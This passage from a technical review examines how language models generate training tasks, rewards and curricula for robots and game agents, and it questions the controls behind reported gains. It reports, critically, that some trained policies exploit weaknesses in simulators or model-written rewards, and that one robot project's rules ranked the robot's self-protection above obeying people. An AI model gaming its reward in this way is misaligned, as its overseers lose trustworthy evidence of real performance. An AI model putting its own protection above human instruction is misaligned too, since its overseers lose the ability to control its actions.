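Generated tasks can also train a planner, which decides what to do and leaves the movements to existing skills. In *EmboMatrix*, Lei, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained small language models to read a scene description and a request, then write a full sequence of actions from a set of 13, such as "open" and "pick up". For common actions, the simulator moves the object to a valid position without simulating the motion. As with PARTNR's fine-tuned planner, the training cannot teach a robot to grasp.

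The tasks take place in 45 scenes from the BEHAVIOR-1K benchmark. A language model invents people who might be there, such as a coach and a yoga teacher in a gym, and simulated conversations among them produce requests for the robot. Other components turn each request into formal goals, arrange the objects, and check that the robot can handle them.

GPT-4 rated the variety of these tasks at 8.4 out of 10, compared with 4.7 for tasks generated without conversations. However, the rating prompt specified a low score if the tasks did not mention specific people. The conversations supply such names, so the higher score is poor evidence that the tasks require more varied behaviour.

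The planner learns by reinforcement learning. For an action sequence that the program can read, the reward is

$$R = 0.5 + \min(1,\ 0.2\,m) + 30\,\frac{k}{K}$$

where m is the number of relevant objects that the robot interacts with, and k is the number of the task's K goals that hold at the end. An unreadable sequence scores −1. If a robot handles three relevant objects and achieves one of two goals, its reward is 0.5 + 0.6 + 15 = 16.1.

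The training method is GRPO, which needs differences in reward within a group of attempts. The middle term can still provide these differences when every attempt misses every goal. When Lei and colleagues removed this term, training made little progress.

The middle term can strongly affect training despite its small size, because GRPO divides by the spread of rewards within the group. If nothing else varies, a difference of 0.2 can produce as strong an update as a difference of 30. Early in training, the planner may therefore learn to handle relevant objects without any useful purpose. Once some attempts achieve goals, the last term dominates.

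### How close EmboMatrix's tests are to its training

In the best-known result, the 7-billion-parameter model beat DeepSeek-R1, a general model with 671 billion parameters, by an average of 9.5 percentage points across two benchmarks, but the results on each were quite different. Each benchmark contains 100 tasks, and every model attempted each task ten times.

| Model | EmboMatrix's own benchmark | Embodied Agent Interface |
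|---|---|---|
| 1.5B before training | 3.8% | 0.2% |
| 1.5B after training | 48.7% | 8.9% |
| 7B before training | 5.5% | 4.1% |
| 7B after training | 65.8% | 62.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 51.6% | 58.2% |

EmboMatrix's generator produced the tasks in the first benchmark, although people verified them and the planner had not trained on them. Other researchers built the second benchmark, but it too is based on BEHAVIOR, the source of the training scenes. Neither benchmark tests the planner in a substantially different environment.

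The 7B model led DeepSeek-R1 by 14.2 points on the first benchmark and 4.7 on the second. The smaller lead comes from only 100 tasks, and a different selection could easily have erased it. DeepSeek-R1 scored higher on the second benchmark's appliance tasks, 79.5% to 70.0%. The 7B model had also been trained extensively in this simulator, while DeepSeek-R1 had not been trained there at all.

A test made by the same generator as the training tasks can overstate how much a model has improved. The smaller model's score rose by 45 points on EmboMatrix's own benchmark but by only 9 on the other. Lei and colleagues attribute the weak transfer to the original model's limited ability.

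The 7B model's 59-point gain on the outside benchmark is too large to be chance, so practice on generated tasks helped. Some of the gain may reflect learning to write actions in the required format, which the reward encourages directly. There was no comparison with a planner that had practised on BEHAVIOR's human-written activities, so it is unclear whether the generated tasks were better than existing ones.

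### Model-written rewards without demonstrations

In EmboMatrix, people designed the reward formula and a language model supplied only the goals. A language model can also write the reward code, and a policy then learns by trial and error without demonstrations.

The RAI Institute, a robotics laboratory, reports that policies trained on model-written rewards often score highly by exploiting weaknesses in the simulator or the reward, without doing the task in a way that would work on a real robot. Repeated revisions guided by a vision-language model did not remove the limits on what the system could learn. According to the institute, scripted policies transfer to real robots more easily and make it easier to include ordinary expectations, such as lifting the arm off the table before moving an object.

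This account is undated, so it may not apply to the coding agents of late 2026. Dong and colleagues describe such agents building environments for robots, and cite SceneSmith, which turns written prompts into simulation-ready indoor scenes. A scene can work in simulation without teaching a policy anything useful, so a stronger test is whether the policy works on a physical robot. In *AnyTask*, Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) automated task design and data generation, and they report that the resulting policies can run on a physical robot without real-world training data.

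### Removing one quality check at a time

Developers often combine several checks, and they can find out which ones matter by removing each in turn, regenerating the data and retraining the policy. None of the robot systems above was tested this way. FATE and RoboGene removed components of their pipelines, but measured the effect on the tasks and not on a trained policy. The closest embodied example is Robo-Instruct, which retrained a program-writing model with different combinations of filtering and rewriting.

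The full experiment has been run on computer-use agents, which operate websites, files and other software and have no body. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent World Model in the Wild*, generated tasks with five checks, then removed one check at a time and fine-tuned the same 4-billion-parameter model on each resulting dataset. They averaged its scores over three outside benchmarks and their own validation set. The last column gives the average without the validation set.

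| Check removed | What the check requires | Average of all four | Average of outside benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 31.9% | 35.3% |
| Solvability | At least one of six attempts succeeds | 29.3% | 33.7% |
| Resistance to pressure | A judge model keeps its verdict when told the opposite | 27.9% | 32.7% |
| Difficulty | At least one of three attempts without hints fails | 26.4% | 32.6% |
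| Unfinished start | The success check fails before the agent acts | 24.1% | 31.1% |
| Agreement | The success check and two judge models agree on every attempt | 22.6% | 28.8% |
| No training | – | 22.3% | 29.5% |

Removing any one of the five checks lowered the overall average by 2.6 to 9.3 points. Including the validation set in that average exaggerates the losses, because its 33 tasks had passed all five checks and so resembled the full training set most closely. On the outside benchmarks alone, the losses were 1.6 to 6.5 points.

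Individual results were less consistent. The score on one web benchmark rose from 38.5% to 44.9% without the solvability check, and the score on a desktop benchmark rose from 17.2% to 24.1% without the test of resistance to pressure. Each condition has only one reported result, so the smaller average losses could be due to chance. The loss from removing the agreement check is more convincing. On the outside benchmarks, the model trained without it did slightly worse than the untrained model.

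This evidence comes from software, and the effect sizes may not carry over to robots, whose tasks can also fail because of contact and motion. But two of the checks would be easy to copy. A developer can use a simulator to confirm, with very little computation, that a task is unfinished at the start, and can compare the success check's results with the verdicts of independent judges.

A simple simulated world would make the robot version of this experiment more practical. Ai2's *ToyBlocks*, released in November 2026, simulates only a robot arm and blocks on a table, and generates tasks and demonstrations automatically. Policies first learn short skills, such as pushing a block or flipping it over, through reinforcement learning and motion planning. A planner then chains these skills into demonstrations of longer tasks. Researchers can change the mix of training data, for instance by adding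 more flipping, and test the policy on tasks kept out of training. ToyBlocks relies on planners and reinforcement learning for its demonstrations, so it doesn't provide evidence about tasks written by language models. But a researcher could add such tasks to it, leave a known share of faulty ones in the training set, and measure how much each kind of fault lowers the policy's success rate.

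## Controlled experiments on generated curricula

In the experiments described so far, the generated tasks formed fixed training sets. When a language model also helps choose what the agent practises next, a rising success rate doesn't show that it chooses well, because almost any extra practice can raise success. More informative experiments compare the model's choices with tasks picked at random, held at a fixed difficulty, arranged by a person or selected by a formula, while keeping the learner and the amount of practice the same. The usual formula favours tasks with high learning progress, meaning those where the agent's success rate has been changing fastest. It doesn't use any information about what the tasks involve, so it is the obvious baseline for a language model.

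### Voyager and OMNI

Voyager, the Minecraft agent that Wang, Xie and colleagues released in 2023, learns by collecting programs rather than by updating the weights of its language model, GPT-4. GPT-4 receives the agent's inventory, its surroundings and lists of the tasks it has completed and failed, and proposes the next task. It then writes a program for the task, which the agent runs, and revises the program using error messages and feedback from the game. In a separate call, GPT-4 judges whether the task is done. Voyager saves working programs in a library that later programs can call. After repeated failures, the agent moves on to another task.

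When Wang, Xie and colleagues replaced this curriculum with a random one, the agent discovered 93% fewer distinct items. A curriculum written by hand also did worse than GPT-4's. The drop is so large partly because many Minecraft items require other items first. An agent cannot mine iron without a stone pickaxe, so it learns nothing from an early request for iron tools. Any curriculum that followed the order of the recipes would probably beat random choice in this game, and GPT-4's training data presumably included plenty of Minecraft guides.

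Zhang, Lehman, Stanley and Clune compared OMNI with a harder baseline, learning progress itself. A known weakness of learning progress is that an agent can keep improving at trivial variants of a task, such as collecting two pieces of wood, then three, then four. OMNI still measures learning progress, but it also uses a language model to judge which tasks are interesting, given what the agent already does well. It then mostly samples tasks that are both learnable and interesting. OMNI outperformed both uniform random sampling and learning progress alone. However, its designers had added many repetitive variants of this kind to the task set. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a language model can filter out such variants than that it can order useful tasks well.

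### OMNI-EPIC and its mixed archive

OMNI selected tasks from an existing list. Its successor, OMNI-EPIC, also writes the environments and their success checks as code, and has no fixed target. It uses a model of what people find interesting to filter new tasks. It builds further tasks on those the agent learns, and revises and retries those the agent fails.

Dong and colleagues report that starting each policy from one trained on an earlier task markedly raises success in simulation. Earlier tasks can therefore prepare an agent for later ones, as any curriculum requires. The result does not show that OMNI-EPIC's model picks better preparatory tasks than another method would.

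OMNI-EPIC's main weakness is that its archive mixes impossible tasks with ones the agent has not yet learned. For example, a robot may fail every attempt to cross a gap between two platforms in a generated course because the gap is slightly too wide for its current policy, or because a coding error left the far platform without a solid surface. The generator may respond to the coding error with narrower gaps, which the robot did not need, while the faulty platform stays in the archive.

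A developer could sort such cases by placing the simulated robot on the far platform and checking whether it falls through, which would take less compute than further attempts.

### Planned stages and evolving terrain

CurricuLLM applies generated curricula to physical skills and plans the stages before training begins. A language model describes the sub-tasks in words, then writes several versions of each in code, with a separate reward and goal for each version. The system trains a policy on every version, and the language model selects the policy whose behaviour best matches the description. Training for the next stage starts from that policy.

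This design makes a fair comparison difficult. If there are five candidates per stage, CurricuLLM trains five policies and keeps the best, which would help even if the stages were in no sensible order. A rival method should therefore get the same total training, including the same number of discarded runs. The plan also stays the same if the learner masters a stage early or gets stuck, although choosing among candidates partly protects against a badly written stage.

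Eurekaverse uses a language model to write programs that build obstacle courses for a four-legged robot, and it revises the courses as training proceeds. It follows Eureka, in which a language model revises reward code. The system trains policies on the courses and selects the terrain programs that produced the best policy. The model then writes the next generation of programs from these, using that policy's training statistics. For instance, if the robot clears low boxes almost every time but falls at wide gaps, the model can change the next courses accordingly.

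Eurekaverse's policies worked on a physical robot as well as in simulation, and outperformed policies trained on human-designed courses. This is one of the few comparisons with a human curriculum, and the real-robot test makes it hard to attribute the result to quirks of the simulator. However, the comparison doesn't separate Eurekaverse's several advantages. Eurekaverse changed the shapes of the obstacles as well as their order, and it selected among policies as it went, while the human courses were fixed.

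### Task selection in RATs

RATs, SimWorld Studio and WEDGE, all from 2026, adapt to the learner in different ways. According to the survey *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026), RATs changes the robot's next goal, while SimWorld Studio changes the environment and its difficulty.

Zhang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Playful Agentic Robot Learning*, describe RATs, short for Robotics Agent Teams. Like Voyager, it collects working programs and leaves its models' weights alone. Before anyone gives the robot a task, it goes through 50 rounds of self-directed play in a simulator:

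1. A language model receives the scene, a summary of the skill library and the recent record of attempts, and proposes several tasks.
2. A formula scores the candidates and picks one.
3. Other model calls plan the task, write the robot's program, run it and check each step. After a failure, a diagnosis guides the next attempt.
4. If the task succeeds, the system extracts reusable functions and adds them to the library. If it fails, the system stores a short lesson.
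5. Every five rounds, it merges duplicate skills and drafts new helper functions for problems that keep coming up.

The formula multiplies novelty by a rescaled version of the learnability score p(1−p):

$$\text{score}(\tau)=\underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{(o,s)}\frac{1}{\sqrt{N(o,s)+1}}}_{\text{novelty}}\times 4\bar r(1-\bar r)$$

Here N(o,s) is the number of earlier attempts to use skill s on object o, n is the number of object-skill pairs in the task, and r̄ is the average estimated reliability of the skills the task requires. A pair the robot has never tried contributes 1, and one it has tried three times contributes 0.5.

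In one recorded round, for example, the robot could see a spray bottle, a cloth, a tissue box, a toilet and a cabinet, and a filter removed the toilet because it was out of reach. The model proposed five tasks, but the simulator could not support one of them, picking up the cloth. The other four were all new and therefore equally novel, so only their reliability estimates distinguished them.

| Proposed task | Estimated reliability | Score |
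|---|---|---|
| Push the top drawer closed | 0.90 | 0.36 |
| Pull the drawer further open | 0.90 | 0.36 |
| Lift the tissue box | 0.19 | 0.62 |
| Put the cloth in the open drawer | 0.05 | 0.19 |

The lifting skill had worked in 5 of 12 uses. RATs used a cautious lower bound of 0.19 instead of the raw success rate of 0.42, so that one lucky success would not make a new skill look dependable. The 0.05 for the cloth is a default value for missing skills. The robot then failed to lift the box in all four attempts, and the system drafted a helper function for centring its grasp. A learnability score that averages the reliability of a task's skills is only a guess at how learnable the task itself is.

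### Curious play and random play

To test whether the choice of tasks matters, Zhang, Ge and colleagues ran another 50 rounds of play on randomly sampled tasks. They compared the resulting skill libraries on 60 new tasks from LIBERO-PRO, a simulated tabletop benchmark. They gave each library to a simple program-writing agent, CaP-Agent0, and to the full RATs system.

| Play before the test | Success with CaP-Agent0 | Success with full RATs |
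|---|---|---|
| None | 23.2% | 36.3% |
| Random tasks | 24.7% | 38.3% |
| Tasks chosen by RATs | 32.3% | 44.3% |

With CaP-Agent0, play on chosen tasks led to a success rate nearly 8 points higher than play on random tasks. With 600 trials per condition, chance variation in the trials is unlikely to explain the gap. But the whole advantage came from the two groups of tasks that vary the objects, where success averaged 49% after chosen play and 24% after random play. In the other four groups, which vary goals and spatial arrangements, success averaged 24% after chosen play and 25% after random play. The curriculum may have led the robot to a few very useful skills for handling objects, without teaching it more in general.

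With the full system, the 6-point gap between chosen and random play could be chance, because each condition had only 300 trials. Zhang, Ge and colleagues report only one score per strategy, so it is also unclear how much a second 50 rounds of play would change either library.

Another control tested whether play helps only because it adds computation. Zhang, Ge and colleagues gave CaP-Agent0 15 turns per task instead of 10, with no play beforehand. Its success rose only from 23.2% to 26.0%, while the 10-turn agent with the learned library reached 32.3%. The play phase used about 30 million tokens, or half a million for each of the 60 test tasks. The five extra turns probably used more, since the ordinary 10-turn agent used about 1.6 million tokens per task. More computation alone therefore does not explain the benefit of play.

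The library also raised CaP-Agent0's success rate from 40.3% to 49.1% in RoboSuite, a simulator the robot had never played in, and its successes on a physical robot from 24 to 31 in 80 trials. The gain on the physical robot is small enough that it could be due to chance. Both tests compared using the library with using no library, so they show that play can help, but not that RATs chose what to play with better than random selection would have.

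### SimWorld Studio and adaptive difficulty

*SimWorld Studio* (Kang, Ye et al., 2026) uses a coding agent to build outdoor scenes in the Unreal game engine and turn them into navigation tasks. Its curriculum experiment has eight difficulty levels, based on path length and obstacle density. The coding agent builds a batch of tasks at the current level, and the navigator, a 9-billion-parameter language model, attempts them. The navigator's failures are then summarized as a short list of rules that stays in its prompt, such as turning around first when the goal is behind it. If its average success passes the threshold for that level, the next batch is harder. Otherwise the level stays the same.

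On a separate navigation benchmark, the navigator succeeded 90% of the time after this curriculum, 72% after practising only at level 3, and 50% with no practice. During the curriculum, its success rate fell each time the level rose and then recovered. The navigator that practised only at level 3 stopped improving about halfway through training.

The 18-point gain over fixed difficulty could come from the wider range of levels rather than their order, because the navigator that stayed at level 3 never practised on the longest paths or the densest obstacles. Kang, Ye and colleagues also included a condition that drew a level at random from all eight, which is a better test of order because it covers the same range. Their headline gains, though, are relative to the fixed level and the untrained navigator.

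Moving up a level also required only a threshold, not a language model. The coding agent's role was to build new scenes on request. In a separate experiment, Kang, Ye and colleagues kept the budget at 200 practice episodes and varied the number of scenes from 1 to 30. More scenes raised the success of a 27-billion-parameter navigator by 5.5 points. The amount of practice was the same, so the gain came from the variety of scenes.

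### WEDGE and the learner's own failures

Two agents can fail at the same difficulty for different reasons. In *From Failures to Learnable Worlds* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), WEDGE builds practice environments around whatever a particular agent finds hard. The task is to find a named object in a simulated house, and each round has six steps:

1. The agent attempts a set of diagnostic tasks.
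2. A language model receives measurements from 15 successes and 15 failures, such as the number of rooms on the route. It proposes a possible weakness and writes a short program to measure it.
3. WEDGE applies the program to all the diagnostic tasks. It keeps the weakness only if success differs enough between the third of tasks with the highest values and the third with the lowest, and if it helps predict failures beyond the weaknesses already found.
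4. It takes the weakness with the largest gap and varies the relevant part of the environment, by moving the object, changing the starting point or generating a new layout.
5. The agent attempts each new environment five times, and WEDGE keeps those where it succeeds two or three times.
6. The agent trains on these, and the diagnosis starts again.

Step 5 is a noisy filter. An environment where the agent's true success rate is 50% passes 62.5% of the time, one at 20% or 80% passes 26% of the time, and one at 5% passes about 2% of the time. The filter therefore removes nearly all the environments where the agent almost never succeeds, but admits some that are fairly easy or fairly hard.

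Zhang, Lin and colleagues tested three agents. DD-PPO, trained by reinforcement learning, struggled most when the target was hard to see. Its success differed by 28.5 points between the tasks with the best and worst visibility. Uni-NaVid, a navigation model, and Gemini 3.8 Flash, a general-purpose model, struggled when they had to travel a large share of the route before the target came into view. Each model's success differed by more than 37 points between tasks where that share was small and tasks where it was large.

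Each agent then practised in one of three ways. "Random" practice used tasks chosen without regard to the agent's record. "Hard" practice used tasks that the agent had often failed, without diagnosing the cause. WEDGE's practice was based on the agent's diagnosed weakness. All three used the same number of environments, trajectories or examples. The table shows success rates in ProcTHOR, which consists of program-generated houses, and in HM3D, which consists of scans of real buildings.

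| Practice | DD-PPO, ProcTHOR | Uni-NaVid, ProcTHOR | Uni-NaVid, HM3D | Gemini, ProcTHOR | Gemini, HM3D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.1% | 51.6% | 69.2% | 41.0% | 57.9% |
| Random | 82.3% | 46.6% | 67.1% | 40.7% | 58.0% |
| Hard | 82.4% | 53.1% | 69.0% | 41.8% | 60.9% |
| WEDGE, one round | 85.4% | 54.5% | 71.4% | 43.7% | 63.5% |
| WEDGE, two rounds | 85.6% | 55.7% | 73.4% | 44.3% | 64.2% |

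One round of WEDGE beat hard practice in all five columns, by 1.4 to 3 points. Only the 3-point lead with DD-PPO, measured over 1,550 episodes, is too large to be easily explained by luck in the test episodes. The agreement among the columns is encouraging, although four of them come from just two agents. WEDGE's lead over random practice with Uni-NaVid overstates its benefit, because random practice made that agent worse. All the practice took place in ProcTHOR, so the gains in HM3D suggest that the agents learned something that applies beyond ProcTHOR's houses.

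Gemini's weights did not change. Instead, its prompt included one worked example chosen from 64 successful attempts. Its success rose by 7 points on the routes with the longest blind stretches, where the gain should appear if the diagnosis was right, and changed little or not at all on routes with shorter stretches. DD-PPO similarly improved most at finding small objects such as bowls and alarm clocks.

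For DD-PPO, the comparison with hard practice does not isolate the effect of matching the policy's weakness, because WEDGE also removed hopeless environments. The hard set consisted of the environments where DD-PPO succeeded least often, and some of those may have been hopeless. A further experiment helps separate the two effects. When DD-PPO trained on all 4,215 environments that matched its weakness, without the five-attempt filter, it reached 84.4%. Training on the 668 that passed the filter gave 85.4%, a difference small enough to be chance. Most of the gain over the original policy therefore came from matching the weakness. The filter's clearer benefit is that it produced at least as good a policy with 16% of the environments.

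The diagnosis also made the search for useful environments more efficient. WEDGE evaluated about 4,200 candidates to find as many difficult object placements as an undirected search found in about 8,400, so it needed 21,000 fewer attempts.

### Predicting the consequences of a curriculum decision

All the systems above judge a task mainly by how the agent does on that task. But an easy task is often worth practising because it prepares the agent for another one. In *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models*, Pappalardo, Herr and Rocktäschel (2026) asked whether a language model can predict these indirect benefits.

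Choosing tasks by learning progress alone, which means always picking the one with the fastest expected improvement, gives the best curriculum if three conditions hold: every task matters equally, practising one task doesn't change performance on the others, and practice doesn't affect how fast the agent learns later. Real curricula usually violate the last two. Recent progress also doesn't help in choosing among tasks the agent has never succeeded at, because they all show zero progress.

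Their test environment was Craftax, a two-dimensional survival game in which the player gathers materials, makes tools, fights creatures and descends through nine regions. They wrote 256 goals for it, from collecting one piece of wood to killing monsters in the last region. Gemini 3.7 Flash received a long description of the game's rules and of the learner, and answered two kinds of question before training began:

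- If the agent gets better at goal A, will that help it achieve goal B, or make later practice on B more productive?
- On which other goals would the agent normally be competent before direct practice on this goal starts to pay off? (The model could name up to three, or answer that practice would work from the start.)

Each of the five rounds of questions covered all 65,280 ordered pairs of goals, with the goals listed in a different order. Grouping the goals into blocks kept this to 480 queries for each type of learner. The strength of a link from goal A to goal B is the share of rounds in which the model predicted it.

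The curriculum combines these predictions with measured progress. In simplified form, the main score for practising goal m is

$$S(m)=\sqrt{|\text{LP}(m)|}\;\big[\,w(m)+D(m)\,\big]$$

LP(m) is the recent rate of change in success on m, w(m) is how much the developer cares about m, and D(m) is the predicted benefit of m to other goals. The full method rescales w and D so that neither far outweighs the other. To compute D, the system follows the strongest chain of up to two links from m to each goal the agent has not yet mastered, and multiplies by 0.3 for each link.

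Suppose the only target is to hold 64 pieces of wood. If all five rounds link "32 wood" directly to the target, D for "32 wood" is 0.3. If four of the five rounds link "16 wood" to "32 wood", and none links "16 wood" directly to the target, D for "16 wood" is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.072. Progress on either goal now counts, even while success on the target is zero.

The answers to the second question give each unlearned goal a readiness score. If the model lists only "32 wood" as evidence for "64 wood", and the agent currently achieves "32 wood" 40% of the time, the readiness of "64 wood" is 0.4. The curriculum chooses 80% of goals by the main score, 10% by readiness and 10% at random. The language model receives no information about training progress, so the curriculum adapts only because the agent's measured success changes.

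#### Training for a single goal

Pappalardo and colleagues first trained agents for one target goal at a time, with the other 255 goals available as practice. Every method had about 1.5 billion game steps and was run five times. Agents that practised only the target never succeeded in the final test on any of the four targets.

| Target | Learning progress alone | With the model's predictions |
|---|---|---|
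| Reach the Dungeon | 2% | 44% |
| Hold 64 wood | 0% | 17% |
| Place a furnace | 0% | 79% |

On the fourth target, defeating a skeleton, both methods finished at a similar level, but the agent with the predictions reached 50% success sooner in every pair of runs.

When only the target counts, the plain learning-progress method has no basis for choosing among practice goals, so it spreads practice evenly until the target first shows progress. Because this might make the comparison seem unfair, Pappalardo and colleagues ran the method again with half the weight on the other goals. The agent learned to defeat skeletons faster than before, though still more slowly than the agent with the predictions. It did worse than before at reaching the Dungeon and still never achieved the wood or furnace goals.

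The predicted benefits to other goals mattered much more than the readiness scores. Without the predicted benefits, every method ended with zero success on the wood and furnace targets. Adding readiness scores made some improvements happen earlier but delayed progress on the furnace.

Pappalardo and colleagues tested the predicted links between goals indirectly, without comparing them with measured transfer. They shuffled the goal names in the network of links, which kept its shape but made its content meaningless. The shuffled version kept some of the benefit, so the curriculum can tolerate many wrong predictions. But in the shuffled runs that succeeded on the Dungeon and the furnace, a real prerequisite, such as getting a wooden pickaxe, had received a high value by chance. The benefit seems to depend on the curriculum giving enough practice on one or two crucial prerequisites.

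The size of the gains is uncertain. Final success on the Dungeon target had a standard deviation of about 27 percentage points between runs. Average success also rose with the length of the chain of links the system followed, from 16% with one link to 44% with two and 54% with three. Pappalardo and colleagues chose the targets after trial runs and dropped two that no method had learned, so some curriculum was already known to work on each of the remaining four.

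#### Training for all 256 goals

When every goal counted equally, the predictions helped less. The agent learned slightly faster at first, but by the end its average success was about the same as with learning progress alone. On average, about 94% of the goals that either method achieved were achieved by both. Both methods did better than either random choice or a curriculum that favoured goals of intermediate difficulty.

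The predictions helped more when the agent could temporarily switch to the behaviour it had learned for another goal, for instance to collect wood while trying to build something. With the predictions, this agent averaged 31.3% success over all the goals, compared with 25.5% for learning progress alone, and it had some success on 41% of them, compared with 32%. Knowing which goals support one another is presumably more useful to an agent that can directly reuse what it has learned.

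This suggests asking a language model about prerequisites when the target task is far beyond the agent's current skills and the agent has always failed at it. If the aim is broad competence and the agent is already making measurable progress, a formula may do nearly as well. Robots may be harder because Craftax has exact recipes, which the model had in its prompt, while there are no such rules for working out whether practice at opening drawers helps a robot open a dishwasher. The method also ignores harmful effects, such as a new skill interfering with an old one.

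### Order, content and extra computation

These experiments give a language model credit for several different things. The table sorts the main comparisons by what they kept the same.

| Comparison | Kept the same | What differed |
|---|---|---|
| Voyager: chosen or random tasks | The rest of the agent | Which tasks, and their order |
| RATs: chosen or random play | 50 rounds of play | Which tasks, and their order |
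| RATs: play or extra attempts | Roughly the same computation | Whether the agent practised beforehand |
| SimWorld Studio: rising or fixed level | The navigator and its way of learning | Range of difficulty, and order |
| SimWorld Studio: 1 or 30 scenes | 200 practice episodes | Variety of scenes |
| WEDGE: diagnosed weakness or past failures | Number of environments or examples | Which environments |
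| Craftax: with or without predictions | The 256 goals and the number of steps | How much practice each goal got, and when |

The evidence about content is the strongest. WEDGE and RATs both did better than controls with the same amount of practice, and the RATs experiment with extra attempts makes computation an unlikely explanation for the benefit of play. Only OMNI and the Craftax study compared a language model with learning progress. Both used the model to supplement the learning-progress formula, not replace it, so neither shows that a language model would do better alone.

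None of these comparisons isolates the effect of task order. Even in Craftax, where the list of goals was fixed, the curricula differed in how much practice each goal received. To test order, a researcher could record every task that an adaptive curriculum selects, then give the same tasks to a new agent in shuffled order. If the new agent did equally well, the benefit would come from which tasks were selected, not from their order. A third agent could receive the recorded tasks in their original order. Because those tasks were chosen in response to the first agent's successes and failures, comparing the third agent with the first would show how much the curriculum gained by adapting to its own learner.

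## Observations of agents that practise tasks set by a model

The largest systems in which a model sets an agent's tasks had no control groups, unlike the curriculum experiments. Their developers ran the loop of task-setting and practice and recorded the results. These records can show that the loop runs, how much usable practice it yields and how much human help it needs, but not that the choice of tasks caused an agent's improvement.

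### The human data behind SIMA 2

Google DeepMind's SIMA 2 agent plays 3D video games using only the screen image, a keyboard and a mouse. The SIMA Team built it by fine-tuning Gemini Flash-Lite, a small general-purpose model, in three research environments and seven commercial games (*SIMA 2*, December 2025).

People supplied most of the training data. Some played freely and described their actions afterwards. Others worked in pairs, where one gave live instructions and the other played, so that each instruction came before the actions it caused. Players also attempted set tasks from saved points in the games. Gemini Pro then took a relatively small number of good recordings and wrote reasoning and dialogue to go with the actions, which the team calls "bridge data". Finally, the agent trained by reinforcement learning on tasks with automatic checks. People had proposed most of these tasks,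 and the team kept only those that a person could finish in the time allowed.

Without this training, Gemini Flash-Lite succeeded in 3.2% of attempts across the ten training environments, and the larger Gemini Pro succeeded in 7.0%. A practice loop that started from either model would have had few successes to learn from.

The team also tested SIMA 2 in games it had never trained on. It beat its predecessor, SIMA 1, by more than 10 percentage points in ASKA, a Viking survival game, and on 50 Minecraft tasks from the MineDojo benchmark. SIMA 2 completed 26 of the 50 Minecraft tasks at least once, while SIMA 1 completed two. The tests are also hard for people new to the games, who succeeded on their first attempts at a subset of the tasks about 19% of the time in Minecraft and 32% in ASKA.

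### Practice in ASKA and in generated worlds

SIMA 2's practice loop adds two more Gemini models, a task setter and a scoring model:

1. The task setter sees the current state of the game and gives an instruction that the agent can probably carry out.
2. SIMA 2 attempts it. The task setter can follow the agent's progress within the episode and change the task.
3. The scoring model watches the video and gives a score from 0 to 100, based on whether the agent completed the task and whether it took unnecessary actions. A score of 50 or more counts as success.
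4. SIMA 2 trains on the scored attempts, and the cycle repeats.

The task setter can also receive the agent's evaluation results and set more tasks for the agent's weaker skills. The team adjusted the scoring prompt until the scores agreed with people's preferences between pairs of recordings.

The first experiment used a fixed set of ASKA tasks, such as gathering berries or opening the workshop menu, instead of a task setter. The original agent reached 50 points on fewer than a quarter of the tasks. After several rounds of practice, it did so on all of them, and its average score exceeded that of people who had played ASKA for at least several hours.

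However, the same model supplied both the training rewards and these scores, so part of the rise may come from behaviour that the model scores too highly. The rubric also penalises unnecessary actions, so a person who completed a task indirectly might score lower than the agent. The team had already written separate checks for ASKA that read the text on the screen, and scores from those checks would have been more independent evidence.

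The second experiment used the full loop, with a prompt that directed the task setter towards gathering, crafting, menus and building. The agent had struggled with ASKA's unfamiliar crafting menu but learned to use it after focused practice. The team then instructed the agent by hand through a new game, and the agent built a shelter within an hour, getting much further than the original SIMA 2. This result does not depend on the scoring model, but it is a milestone that the agent reached under human direction, not a success rate.

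For the third experiment, the team used Genie 3, a world model that generates interactive scenes from text or an image. SIMA 2 practised in urban scenes, mainly on navigation tasks such as finding a lollipop in a sweet shop, and the team tested it in natural scenes. Scores rose on nearly all the training tasks, often by 25 points or more, and on most of the test tasks. The agent therefore seems to have learned something that applies beyond the scenes it practised in. But Genie 3 generated both sets of scenes, and Gemini scored the agent in both, so the agent may also have learned to exploit quirks of either model.

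### The task setter's share of the gain

The first experiment shows that practice, scoring and retraining can produce large gains without a task setter. The second added the task setter but used different tasks and a different test, so comparing the two does not show how much the task setter contributed. No experiment varied how the tasks were chosen while keeping the scoring model and the amount of practice the same. A short list of crafting tasks written by a person might have taught the agent to use the menu just as well.

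### AutoRT's office robots

AutoRT had applied model-set tasks to physical robots almost two years earlier. Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues (2024), in *AutoRT*, ran it for seven months in four office buildings. They used 53 robots in total, each with one arm and most on mobile bases, and more than 20 ran at once at the busiest times. The robots made about 77,000 attempts at more than 6,650 different instructions. Each attempt went as follows:

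1. The robot drove to a place where it was likely to find objects.
2. A vision-language model described the scene and listed five objects in it.
3. A language model read the description and a set of written rules, and proposed tasks.
4. In a second call, a language model compared each task with the rules. It either rejected the task with a reason or chose a way to carry it out.
5. The system picked one of the accepted tasks at random, and the robot or a human operator attempted it.

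The rules began with a version of Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics that ranks protecting the robot above obeying people. Other rules excluded tasks that involved people, animals, sharp objects, electrical equipment or anything heavier than a book, and tasks that needed two arms.

The robots could carry out a task in three ways: a script that could only pick things up, an early VLA called RT-2, or teleoperation. The choice depended partly on how many people were available. When one person supervised three robots, the system requested teleoperation in fewer than a third of episodes.

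| Control | Episodes | Share of episodes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script | 73,293 | 95% | 21% |
| Teleoperation | 3,060 | 4% | 82% |
| RT-2 | 936 | 1% | 4.7% |

These rates imply about 18,000 successes, or 23% of all attempts. Teleoperation accounted for 4% of the attempts but about 14% of the successes, and its motions were much more varied than the script's. RT-2 did so badly in the unfamiliar offices that Ahn and colleagues used it less often.

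#### Variety and the written rules

Ahn and colleagues measured the variety of the instructions by the average distance between their embeddings. On this scale, completely unrelated instructions would be about 1.41 apart. AutoRT's averaged 1.10 or 1.14, depending on which model described the scenes, slightly more than the 1.07 for the hand-designed tasks of the earlier RT-1 dataset. AutoRT's images were also more varied than RT-1's, mainly because the robots worked in more varied places. People added to this variety by scattering objects from a collection of more than 100 around the buildings and swapping them every day.

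In a test on five scenes, 83% of the language model's 75 proposed tasks were feasible, compared with 52% for a program that paired random verbs with visible objects and produced requests such as "open keyboard".

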